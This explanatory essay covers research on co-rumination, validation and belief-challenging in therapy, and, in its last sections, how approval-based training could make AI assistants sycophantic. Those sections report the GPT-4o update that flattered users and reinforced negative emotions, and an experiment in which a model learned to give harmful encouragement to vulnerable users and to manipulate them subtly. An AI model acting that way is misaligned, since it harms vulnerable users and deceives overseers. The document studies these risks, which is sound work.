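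How friends discuss a problem probably matters too. Belgian researchers distinguished co-brooding, in which friends dwell passively on a problem and how bad it feels, from co-reflection, in which they try to understand it. Co-brooding predicted more depressive symptoms in girls over two to three months. Rose's questionnaire mixes the two, with items on working out the reasons for a problem as well as on bad feelings.

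Nearly all of this research concerns young people. The studies in the 2017 meta-analysis covered ages 12 to 22, and the average girl co-ruminated more than about 70% of boys. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being*, which surveyed a representative sample of British adults, found no difference between men and women. Dong and colleagues found a stronger link between co-rumination and depression among undergraduates and adults than among adolescents, so people may not outgrow the harm.

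### Sympathetic listeners and listeners who recast the event

Questionnaires about friendships cannot show how a listener's reply affects the person talking, because researchers don't control the reply. Nils and Rimé (2012) controlled it in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, a study of 89 psychology students who each brought a friend, partner or sibling. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about girls forced into prostitution, cruelty to animals in livestock markets, and Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student learned how to behave in the conversation afterwards.

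Some students had to listen sympathetically and offer support without giving an opinion about the film. Others had to stay emotionally neutral and recast what the guest had seen, by pointing out that the footage had helped to change laws and close the markets, and that people also do good things, such as developing vaccines. A third group both sympathized and recast the film, and a fourth did neither. The guests rated how upset they were after the conversation, and again two days later after watching the film a second time. The table gives the averages.

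| Listener | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Rated benefit (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic and recasting | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Sympathetic only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Recasting only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Guests were less upset if the listener had reframed the film, and two days later the difference was 1.4 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Sympathy made guests feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but also somewhat more upset. Both effects were gone two days later, so sympathy alone seems to have had no lasting effect on how guests felt about the film.

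The guests did not seem to notice which conversations had helped. Two days later, they rated whether the talk had made them feel better, given them a new perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Those with a sympathetic listener gave slightly higher ratings, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < .10). Those whose listener had reframed the film were less upset, but they did not rate the conversation as reliably more beneficial than the others did.

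Nils and Rimé's design also helps answer whether a reply can combine sympathy with a different view of the matter, a question the research on compliments left open. People who got both felt about as close to the listener as those who got sympathy alone, and were about a point less upset. The researchers found no sign that one interfered with the other.

The listeners who recast the film, however, were instructed to insist that the guest's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before offering the more hopeful view. Even the supposedly neutral ones therefore acknowledged the guest's feelings, so the experiment cannot show that recasting works without that acknowledgment.

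The experiment also gave the listeners an easy task. They had true, encouraging facts about the film, which a friend seldom has about a divorce, and the film threatened the guests' view of human nature rather than their view of themselves. In Marigold's studies, people with low self-esteem did not welcome reassurance about their own setbacks. Someone who has just lost a job may find "it will lead to something better" much less convincing than the guests found the news about the livestock markets.

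### Does it help to get it off your chest?

Most people believe that venting, or talking about a painful experience, relieves it. Nils and Rimé explain that venting often fails because a person who describes an event again recalls it, interprets it the same way as before, and so feels the same emotion again. Only a new interpretation would change the feeling. Yet soon after an upsetting event, people usually want comfort, and the more intense the event, the more listeners touch and console them and the less they discuss it.

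Earlier evidence partly supports this. In a 1998 study, Catrin Finkenauer and Bernard Rimé found that emotional events people had talked about still affected them about as much as events they had kept secret. This comparison could hide a benefit of talking, because people talk more often about events that upset them more. Emmanuelle Zech and Rimé avoided the problem in 2005 by asking people to talk to an experimenter about a past event, about their feelings or about something unemotional. Talking about emotions did not reduce the event's impact, but people who did so rated the session as more beneficial.

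In two laboratory studies, from 1993 and 2000, however, people who had talked about an upsetting film coped better when they saw it again 48 hours later than people who had only watched it. In 2004, Stephen Lepore and his co-workers compared participants who talked to a supportive listener, talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who had not talked. Whether talking helps may therefore depend partly on how the listener responds.

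Nils and Rimé went further and concluded that simply putting an emotion into words makes it worse. Their data do not support this, because every guest talked about the film and they compared only different kinds of listener.

These experiments suggest that the conversations people value most do not always reduce their distress. The clearest evidence comes from Zech and Rimé, whose participants felt they had benefited from talking about an event even though it troubled them as much as before. Someone who feels less lonely after talking to a sympathetic friend has still benefited, even if the problem hurts as much as it did. No experiment has shown that months of such talks make a person depressed, since each of these experiments tested a single conversation and the long-term studies only observed friends who had chosen each other.

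Friends may be able to stay close while helping each other see a problem differently. *Co-Regulation Within Adolescent Friendships* (2026) examined this kind of help, called "co-reappraisal", among 330 adolescents with an average age of 15. Friends who did more of it also tended to co-ruminate more, but co-reappraisal was associated with better friendships and fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Once the researchers took co-reappraisal into account, co-rumination was associated with worse friendships. The closeness that earlier studies attributed to co-rumination may therefore have come partly from co-reappraisal. However, the adolescents answered everything in one survey, and a good friendship may make co-reappraisal easier.

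## Validating and challenging clients' beliefs in psychotherapy

Therapists who try to improve a client's opinion of herself face the same problem as friends who compliment her. Shrauger and Lund (1975) found that people tend to think an evaluator is more perceptive when his opinion of them matches their own. A client who thinks she is incapable may therefore decide that a therapist who calls her capable is a poor judge of people. Unlike her friends, the therapist may have the job of changing what she believes, and she can end therapy if she chooses.

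If a client with a negative self-view can't dismiss her therapist's praise, she may become anxious. Swann used the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut's term "disintegration anxiety" for the extreme case, in which someone feels empty and disoriented and senses that something is terribly wrong. He thought that self-verification might explain much of what therapists call resistance, clients' tendency to oppose changes for the better. But he cited no study of clients who left a therapist for thinking too well of them, so he was extrapolating here from studies of students and spouses.

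Swann also worried that clients' partners could undermine their progress in therapy. A woman may begin to take pride in her strengths during an hour a week of therapy, then go home to a husband who holds her in contempt. He may urge her to go back to her old self or to give up therapy. Swann based this concern on his experiment with Predmore, in which people changed their self-views less if they sat with a partner who saw them as they saw themselves.

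Therapists have one advantage over spouses, because a client's faults don't reflect on her therapist. The therapist can agree that she has a particular fault and still like her.

### Accepting the feeling

Marsha Linehan, a psychologist at the University of Washington, developed dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) for chronically suicidal people. Therapists now use it widely for borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. *Dialectical Behavior Therapy in a Nutshell* (Dimeff & Linehan, 2001) describes DBT as a cognitive-behavioral treatment, but the therapy combines work on changing behavior with a strong emphasis on accepting clients as they are.

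Therapists convey much of that acceptance through validation, which means telling a client that her reactions make sense given her history or circumstances. A reaction can make sense even if the belief behind it is false. A man who hears a crash downstairs at night and thinks it is a burglar has good reason to be afraid, even if the cat caused the noise.

Linehan distinguished six levels of validation. Suppose a client says, "I forgot my sister's birthday. I ruin everything, and I've felt sick about it all day." Her statement contains a fact (she forgot), a belief (she ruins everything) and a feeling (guilt). The replies below are invented.

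| Level | What the therapist does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listens with full attention | "Tell me what happened." |
| 2 | Reflects back accurately what she said | "You forgot, and you've felt sick about it ever since." |
| 3 | Puts into words something she hasn't said | "I wonder if you're dreading her next call." |
| 4 | Connects the reaction to her past or her biology | "In your family, one mistake meant days of silence. No wonder this feels like a disaster." |
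| 5 | Explains that it makes sense in the present situation | "You love your sister, so of course you feel guilty." |
| 6 | Speaks to her as an equal, not as a fragile patient | "Ouch. I'd feel awful too. Are you going to call her?" |

None of these replies endorses the belief that she ruins everything. Level 4 comes closest because it explains why she would think so, but explaining a belief doesn't make it true. Level 5 suits the guilt, since most people who forgot a sister's birthday would feel some, but not the belief, because one forgotten birthday is poor evidence of ruining everything.

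Validating clients' feelings is harder to separate from agreeing with their beliefs when they describe beliefs as feelings. If a client says "I feel like a failure" and the therapist replies "That makes sense," the client may reasonably conclude that the therapist thinks she is a failure.

### Testing the belief

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy from the idea that depressed people's negative thoughts about themselves, the world and the future help keep them depressed. The therapist and client treat such a thought as a hypothesis and look for evidence for and against it. The therapist works mainly by asking questions, a method called Socratic questioning.

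With the same client, he might start by writing down "I ruin everything" and asking how strongly she believes it. She might answer 90%. He asks what she would count as ruining something, and what else she has ruined lately. She mentions a burnt Christmas dinner. He asks whether anything doesn't fit that belief, and after a while she remembers that her sister asked her in the spring to be her nephew's godmother.

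Then he asks what she thinks will happen if she calls her sister tonight. She predicts her sister will hang up, so they agree that she will call and write down what happens. Suppose the sister is hurt for five minutes and then talks about her holiday. At the next session the client might rate her belief at 60%, and she and the therapist could look for a statement that fits the facts better, such as "I forgot something that mattered to her, and I could put it right."

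The sister might also be furious and tell her that this is the third year running. The therapist has to be ready for that, because a test that can only come out one way is just reassurance. If it happens, they have a real problem to work on, since she does let her sister down and could stop, but it is still much smaller than ruining everything.

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns against "provided discovery", in which the therapist tells the client what she should conclude. For example, the therapist might say, "But you've remembered it every other year!" The client can dismiss that as the therapist's opinion, but the christening is harder to dismiss because she thought of it herself. Similarly, people with low self-esteem accepted a partner's compliment more readily when they explained its meaning themselves. *I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025) likewise identifies reflection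 as the reason people revise their self-views after contradictory feedback.

If Gregg is right that people reject praise only because they don't believe it, cognitive therapy is close to the ideal treatment. But if clients also want to keep their negative self-views, as Swann thinks, some will collect evidence selectively or avoid tasks that would test those views, such as making a phone call.

Swann suggested a method that uses clients' resistance to views that differ from their own. He and his colleagues asked people questions so conservative that even staunch conservatives objected, such as why men always make better bosses than women. After hearing themselves object, the conservatives became slightly more liberal. Similarly, some therapists describe an unassertive client as a complete doormat, hoping that he will protest and then behave more assertively. This seems risky with a client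 who thinks she is worthless, because she may agree with the description.

### Evidence on validation

Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti tested validation in a 2011 experiment in which people under stress described how they felt and received either validating or invalidating replies. Those who received validating replies had less negative emotion and lower physical arousal. The Ohio State experiments on anger had a similar result. They involved 307 students, according to Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way*.

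These results support validating people's feelings, but they don't mean therapists shouldn't question beliefs. The invalidating replies in the Ohio State studies included "That doesn't sound like anger", which denies the emotion itself. Beck's questions would test the client's claim that she ruins everything without disputing that she feels guilty. But another invalidating reply was "Why would that make you angry?" A cognitive therapist could ask nearly the same thing in good faith, and a client who doesn't yet trust him could hear it as an accusation.

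Some of validation's apparent benefit may come from avoiding the harm of invalidation. Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues (2016) found in *The power of invalidating communication* that invalidating feedback predicted emotional, physical and social signs of threat, so a therapist might get much of the benefit just by not contradicting a client's feelings.

The closest test of validation as a treatment is a small trial by Linehan and her colleagues, *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12 step* (2002). They randomly assigned 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder to a year of either full dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) or DBT's main acceptance strategies combined with a twelve-step program like Narcotics Anonymous. All the women also took a substitute opioid and gave urine samples three times a week.

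| | Full DBT | Validation and twelve-step program |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 11 | 12 |
| Stayed for the whole year | 64% | 100% |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose |
| Urine tests positive for opiates, four months after treatment | 27% | 33% |

All the women who received only validation and the twelve-step program stayed in treatment, while four of the 11 in DBT left. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that acceptance keeps people in treatment, although DBT also required more work, and some women may have left because of that. By the end, however, opiate use was rising in the validation group. Women in that group also reported their drug use less accurately than those in DBT, which is surprising if acceptance makes it easier to admit to drug use.

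Both groups used less heroin and had fewer psychological problems than at the start, and their drug tests differed little four months after treatment. If the four women who left DBT were also using the most, their absence could have made DBT look better in the final months. The trial is too small to settle much. It also compared whole treatments, and DBT works on many things besides beliefs, so the trial can't show that a lack of challenges to clients' beliefs caused the late relapse. In an earlier trial, *Dialectical behavior therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder and drug-dependence* (1999), women in DBT reduced their drug use more than women who got the usual treatment, but that trial can't show which part of DBT helped either.

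### Evidence on questioning

*Therapist Use of Socratic Questioning Predicts Session-to-Session Symptom Change in Cognitive Therapy* (Braun, Strunk and colleagues, 2015) studied 55 adults during 16 weeks of cognitive therapy at Ohio State University. Observers rated how much Socratic questioning the therapists did in the first three sessions, and patients completed a symptom questionnaire at the start of each session. Patients improved more after sessions in which their therapist had asked more of these questions than usual (Healio, 2015).

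Because the researchers compared each patient's sessions with that patient's other sessions, fixed differences between patients, such as intelligence or how depressed they were when treatment began, can't explain the result. The relationship between therapist and patient doesn't seem to explain it either. Daniel Strunk told ScienceBlog that questioning predicted improvement "above and beyond the therapeutic relationship". But nobody assigned the therapists to ask more questions in some sessions than in others, and patients who arrive at a session in a slightly better state may be both easier to question and more likely to improve that week.

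In later work from the same group, *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues) reports evidence that questioning reduces symptoms by changing what patients think, as Beck's theory requires. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which clients benefit most, but they also had 55 clients, too few to detect anything but large differences between types of clients.

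Other research gives less support to Beck's explanation. Webb (2019) studied depressed adolescents in cognitive-behavioral therapy, which teaches cognitive skills, such as questioning one's thoughts, and behavioral ones, such as planning activities. Only the behavioral skills predicted improvement. In the birthday example, the phone call might help the client more than discussing what it showed.

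*Symptom-specific effects of counselling for depression compared to cognitive–behavioural therapy* reports that counselling for depression may work by reducing thoughts of being a failure, whereas cognitive-behavioral therapy may work by reducing worry and tension. Counselling for depression is a British treatment that grew out of person-centered therapy. It relies on empathy and on clients exploring their feelings, and does not set out to dispute their beliefs. The findings are therefore nearly the reverse of what one would expect if people's beliefs about themselves changed only when examined. However, the results changed a good deal depending on whether the researchers measured improvement from the first session or the second.

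*Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a 2020 systematic review, found eight studies that related what therapists said to changes in symptoms. Some of the correlations were positive and others negative. They are hard to interpret because therapists adapt to their clients. If a therapist questions beliefs most persistently when a client isn't improving, questioning will correlate with poor results even if it helps.

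### Ordering what a client hears

The psychologist Stephen Finn developed Therapeutic Assessment, which both confirms and challenges clients' beliefs by controlling the order in which they hear their test results. Finn uses personality tests to answer clients' questions about themselves and explores the results with them, whereas psychologists have traditionally used the tests to inform other professionals.

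Thomas and Finn (2023), in *Therapeutic assessment*, describe a depressed man in his twenties, whom they call David, who asked "Am I worthy of dating?" and "Is my brain damaged?" To examine the second question, Thomas had him repeat strings of numbers, and he managed nine digits. She then asked him to talk about a time when his boss had scolded him. His distress rose from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale, and he managed only six digits. After she helped him see the episode more kindly, his distress fell to 5 and he managed nine again. He concluded that shame, not brain damage, kept him from thinking clearly. This resembles Beck's method of testing beliefs, though Thomas chose the test and hoped for a particular result.

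Finn's method sorts findings by how well they fit the client's self-view. Tharinger, Gentry and Finn (2013), in *Therapeutic Assessment with Adolescents and Their Parents*, explain the three levels, which are unrelated to Linehan's:

- Level 1 findings match what the client already thinks, and the assessor presents them first. They put the client at ease and suggest that the test is accurate.
- Level 2 findings reframe or add to the client's view. One woman called herself lazy because she had trouble getting up in the morning, and the assessor told her this was a sign of depression. Most of the session should consist of findings like this.
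- Level 3 findings conflict with the client's view. The assessor presents them last, and only if the rest has gone well. Clients may reject them at first and accept them weeks or months later.

The assessor tries to turn Level 3 findings into Level 2 findings before the final session by giving the client experiences that point the same way. Some findings are too threatening to present without preparation. Tharinger and colleagues give the example of parents who hear for the first time that their child is seriously depressed, and suggest saying "lots of sadness" to parents who are especially afraid of the word. Assessors are just as careful with good news. David thought of himself as a failure with people, but his test scores for understanding himself and others were more than three standard deviations above average. The assessors told him this only at the end, after spending many hours with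 him, and he "lit up".

Finn and Tonsager (1992), in *Therapeutic Effects of Providing MMPI-2 Test Feedback to College Students Awaiting Therapy*, tested an early form of the method on 60 students on a counseling center's waiting list. After all of them were interviewed, 32 took the MMPI-2, a personality test, and discussed the results with the examiner two weeks later, while the other 28 met her to talk about their current concerns. Two weeks after that, the students who had heard their results reported fewer symptoms and higher self-esteem than the others. The two groups felt equally liked by the examiner, so warmth alone doesn't explain the difference.

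The effects in the 1992 study were larger than Therapeutic Assessment's developers now claim. Their website lists follow-up effects of d = .36 for symptoms and .46 for self-esteem, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. These numbers match the *correlations* calculated from the paper's statistics. The same statistics give a d of about 0.8 for symptoms and 1.0 for self-esteem, which would be impressive for a treatment lasting two sessions.

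The true effect may be smaller. Tonsager herself saw every student and knew which treatment each was getting, and the students rated their own improvement. In *Information-Gathering and Therapeutic Models of Assessment*, Finn and Tonsager (1997) say that the two groups received equal attention, but they describe an hour of feedback, while the 1992 paper describes 30 minutes of conversation for the control group. In Australia, Newman and Greenway got similar but smaller effects with 60 clients. They had both groups take the test, so taking it can't account for the benefit.

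When colleagues asked why people feel better after hearing that they are depressed, angry or obsessional, Finn and Tonsager answered with self-verification theory. Clients were relieved that someone saw them as they saw themselves, and one wrote that the results showed her view of herself was "legitimate and not fabrications". But the examiner also praised clients, treated them with compassion and offered new explanations for their difficulties. Swann later cited the study as evidence that negative feedback can be beneficial in a supportive setting. The study supports that claim, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from confirming clients' views of themselves.

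Finn and Swann then studied, with Schroeder and Hahn, how far feedback should depart from a person's self-view. In their 1993 study, university students estimated how they compared with other students on four personality traits and then took a test of those traits. Every student first heard a result that matched their estimate. The researchers then randomly assigned students to hear a second result that matched their estimate, differed mildly from it or differed greatly. Students who heard the mildly different result felt most positive about the assessment and said it affected them most, both at the time and two weeks later.

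Finn and Tonsager took this as support for presenting matching findings first. But every student heard a matching result first, so the study can't show whether the order matters. It tested only the size of the mismatch, using traits such as sociability and students who had not come for help. A result slightly different from one's own estimate may also just be more interesting than one that repeats it and more plausible than one that contradicts it, which is how Gregg would explain the finding.

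Later studies have mostly tested the method as a whole. In one that Tharinger and colleagues describe, 38 adolescents who had harmed themselves received either Therapeutic Assessment or an ordinary assessment. In the Therapeutic Assessment group, 75% came to their next appointment, compared with 40% in the other group. According to Thomas and Finn, a 2021 meta-analysis by Durosini and Aschieri found fewer symptoms, higher self-esteem and greater motivation for treatment among clients who received Therapeutic Assessment. These results don't isolate the effect of the order of the feedback, the part of the method that depends most on Swann's theory.

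### When challenge does harm and when acceptance does

Challenging a belief can do harm if the belief is true. The client with the contemptuous husband may say, "He thinks I'm stupid." A therapist who repeatedly asks for evidence against this may teach her to doubt an accurate perception. Beck's method should prevent that if the therapist really wants to know whether the belief is true, but therapists find its Socratic questioning among the hardest skills to learn, and those who do it clumsily assume that a depressed person's beliefs must be distorted.

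Challenge is also more likely to fail with clients who don't trust the therapist. Aschieri, van Emmerik and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Assessment Methods*, report that nobody has studied which clients collaborative assessment is unsuitable for. They cite a suggestion by Jan Kamphuis and Finn that clients need at least some willingness to trust what another person tells them, which strongly paranoid people and people in court-ordered treatment may lack. Finn and Tonsager's original trial excluded anyone who seemed suicidal or psychotic, so it provides little evidence about the people whom a badly timed challenge might hurt most.

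Acceptance does harm when the therapist comes to share the client's view. Allan Harkness and Scott Lilienfeld called this the "clinical hermeneutics error", in which a therapist adopts the client's view so fully that he loses track of what is normal and underestimates how ill the client is. Finn and Tonsager consider it a common but not fatal mistake, because good therapists alternate between adopting a client's perspective and stepping back from it. They think test results can help with both. The heroin trial suggests another danger, that clients may stay in a treatment they like while the behavior that brought them there returns.

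Therapists who only accept a client's self-view may also withhold something the client needs to know. A man who was about to be released from prison once came to thank Raymond Corsini, a psychologist there. Corsini's only record of him was of a test two years earlier, after which he had told the man that he had a high IQ. The man's family, teachers and friends had always called him stupid or crazy, and he had believed them. Corsini's remark contradicted this self-view, and nobody had prepared the man for it. But it explained things he already knew about himself, such as why he solved crossword puzzles better than his friends and preferred chess to checkers. This is only an anecdote, and prisoners who shrugged off similar news would have had no reason to come back to thank him. But if Corsini had only told the man that it must be hard to feel stupid, the man would probably have gone on believing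 that he was.

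## How approval training could teach an assistant to confirm a low self-view

An AI assistant learns partly from records of which responses people liked. Whether this would teach it to agree with users' negative self-views depends mostly on whose approval the company records, and how.

### From ratings to replies

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then on examples of good replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes several replies to a message, and the company scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

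People can't score millions of replies by hand, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, and training adjusts the numbers so that their differences predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, if one reply scores d points higher than another, the predicted share of raters who prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 1 means about 73% prefer the higher-scoring reply.

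A reward model reproduces people's preferences, including the bad ones. If raters prefer agreement to accuracy, replies that agree will score higher, and the assistant will become sycophantic, tending to say what users want to hear at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Some users may want to hear something unflattering about themselves, and an assistant that agrees with them that they are useless is also sycophantic.

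### Whose approval the company records

Paid raters usually judge replies to messages that other people wrote. When a rater reads "I am worthless," the message isn't about her, so self-verification theory doesn't predict which reply she will prefer. She is judging what someone should say to a stranger. Her ratings could teach an assistant to confirm low self-views only if she thought confirming them was right or didn't notice that a reply did so.

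Users' own feedback is different because the person who approves is the person the reply is about. Users may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies shown side by side. Companies can also count return visits, which don't require users to judge any particular reply.

The kind of user feedback matters because Kwang and Swann's results differed between measures. The table pairs each kind with the human studies that most resemble it. For people with negative self-views, a positive E − V means they leaned toward praise, and a negative one means they leaned toward criticism.

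| Signal from the user | Closest measure in the human studies | E − V |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Feelings about the feedback | +.16 |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Ratings of which feedback people would prefer | +.14 |
| Choice between two replies | Choices between pieces of feedback | −.14 or −.21 |
| Return visits | Choices between evaluators | −.04 |
| Return visits | Relationship quality, low rejection risk | −.14 |

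Choices between pieces of feedback have two values of E, .18 and .11, because Kwang and Swann's paper supports both. The matches are rough. For example, returning to a chatbot is only loosely like staying married, in that both involve going back to a source whose opinion one knows.

There is some reason to expect thumbs-up ratings to favor praise and return visits to favor replies that match the user's view of himself. A user rates a reply within seconds of reading it, and people who react quickly tend to favor praise whatever they think of themselves. He decides whether to come back hours or days later, when he has had time to compare the reply with what he believes about himself. The assistant also won't leave him, so its criticism carries little risk of rejection.

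### A worked illustration

Suppose a company trains an assistant on users' choices between a favorable and an unfavorable reply about themselves, and 30% of these users have negative self-views. If E is .18 and V is .32, liking for praise is .18 + .32 = .50 standard deviations above average among users with positive self-views and .18 − .32 = −.14, or .14 below average, among users with negative ones.

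A model that cannot distinguish the 70% of users with positive self-views from the 30% with negative ones can learn only the average over all users, which is .7 × .50 + .3 × (−.14) = .31. Because the average is positive, the model would learn to praise everyone, including users who would prefer not to be praised.

The result changes if the model can use what the user has written. Feedback on replies to "I am worthless" comes mostly from people with negative self-views, so for these messages praise is worth about −.14 and the unfavorable reply scores higher. The model can learn this without a concept of self-esteem, because it only has to give different replies to messages that contain different words.

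Many messages reveal the user's self-view less clearly than "I am worthless" does. If, given the message, the user has a negative self-view with probability q, praise is worth .18 + (1 − 2q) × .32, which is negative only when q is above 78%. The assistant would therefore still praise someone who complains about a bad day, but might not praise someone who writes that he has always been a failure.

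| | E = .18 | E = .11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of praise if the model can't tell users apart | +.31 | +.24 |
| Value of praise if the message reveals a negative self-view | −.14 | −.21 |
| Certainty at which criticism begins to score higher | 78% | 67% |

This calculation is only an illustration. The 30% is invented, and the values of E and V come from only six studies, whose participants weren't in distress and often had more extreme self-views than ordinary users. It also leaves out every other reward signal, and a modest penalty for unkind replies could easily outweigh a preference of .14.

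The choice of measure matters even more. With the values for feelings (.29 for E and .13 for V), praise scores +.34 if the model can't tell users apart and +.16 if the message reveals a negative self-view. Training on thumbs-up clicks might therefore never teach an assistant to criticize anyone, no matter how much it could learn about its users.

### Why gloom is likelier than insult

Even if unfavorable replies scored higher, an assistant would be unlikely to learn to answer "Yes, you are worthless." Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already writes sometimes, and models rarely insult users who are upset.

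A second calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Companies usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. Under the standard penalty, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that before training the model answers "I am worthless" with reassurance about 95% of the time, with gentle agreement 5% of the time, and with an insult once in 10,000 replies. A value of −.14 means that roughly 58% of users with negative self-views would choose an unfavorable reply over a favorable one, which makes d about .32. If β is .1, training multiplies the odds of each unfavorable reply over reassurance by about 25. Gentle agreement then makes up 57% of replies, while insults are still rarer than one in 800.

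Users surely like gentle agreement more than an insult, but the example assumes they like both equally. An insult suggests that the speaker wants nothing to do with the user, and Seih and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem seemed more willing to accept criticism when it was vaguely worded. Companies also test their models for abusive replies.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, give an example of the likelier result. A user says that he has failed an exam and his whole future is ruined, and the assistant replies, "You're probably right." They call this cognitive sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's interpretation or judgment, and distinguish it from affective sycophancy, in which the assistant amplifies an emotion, for example by affirming despair. Du and colleagues were proposing a classification and report no data on how often either kind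 occurs, but their example resembles the conversation between Nina and Leah, in which neither said anything unkind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began restoring the previous version, having concluded that the new one was behaving badly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback.

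In a longer explanation on May 2, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had aimed to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions." This is the best evidence from a company that training for approval can make an assistant confirm gloomy feelings as well as flattering beliefs. However, OpenAI gave no examples or figures and did not mention users who thought badly of themselves, so the doubts could have been about a spouse or a doctor.

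OpenAI's explanation fits the argument about users' own feedback. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the clicks to see whether the sycophancy went away.

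Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared it with the old one on clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the new version won these tests because people came back to it more often, and daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. This is a second-hand account, and OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns." If The Decoder's account is right, return visits can shape an assistant even when the company doesn't use them as a reward signal. Choosing whichever of two finished models people return to more often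 selects for the same qualities as training on return visits, though less precisely.

The investigation reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) begins with emails that OpenAI's leaders received that March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Swann would expect people to feel this way about someone who confirms their self-views, but a person ChatGPT had called a genius might write the same email.

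After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users enjoy at first but soon find annoying. It may not help users with negative self-views, because in Swann's studies the preference for confirmation was stronger among married people than among dating couples. If relationships with assistants develop in the same way, training on long-term satisfaction could reward confirmation more than training on quick clicks does.

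### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model trained on user feedback could learn to treat a small group of users differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another language model simulated the users and rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

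In the therapy-like conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and they approved of replies that encouraged them. The model almost never encouraged them before training, but it began to within a few rounds, and its replies became more extreme as training went on.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users sensible. A minority, as small as 2%, still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and the others good advice. The majority's disapproval did not prevent this because it applied to conversations with different cues.

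This supports the step in the illustration from +.31 to −.14, which requires the model to answer one group differently from everyone else. "I am worthless" is at least as clear a cue as a hint that someone is gullible, and users with negative self-views probably make up far more than 2% of the total. But the experiment can't show what real users reward, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would like. The simulated vulnerable users also wanted encouragement to do something, not agreement that they were failures.

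Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety training between rounds and, separately, by using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, and filtering sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A model that confirmed only low self-views could also pass such tests, especially if it did so sympathetically.

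### What people like in an agreeable assistant

Experiments mostly find that people like assistants that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had told to either justify or condemn what they had done. In both, people rated the agreeable assistant's replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Their ratings of how likely they were to use it again for similar questions were 13% higher.

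The 13% figure is based on what people said they would do, as the researchers did not count actual visits. It also compares two extremes. The disagreeable assistant in the live experiment was instructed to treat the person's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," so some of the difference may be dislike of a harsh assistant. An assistant that weighed both sides might have lost less approval.

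Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In one of their examples, a user thinks he did something wrong and the assistant tells him he did what was right for him. They count this as sycophancy, although it contradicts him, because it tells him what he implicitly wants to hear. According to self-verification theory, some users may want to hear that they did wrong. An assistant that had learned to please these users would look honest on a measure that only counts affirmation.

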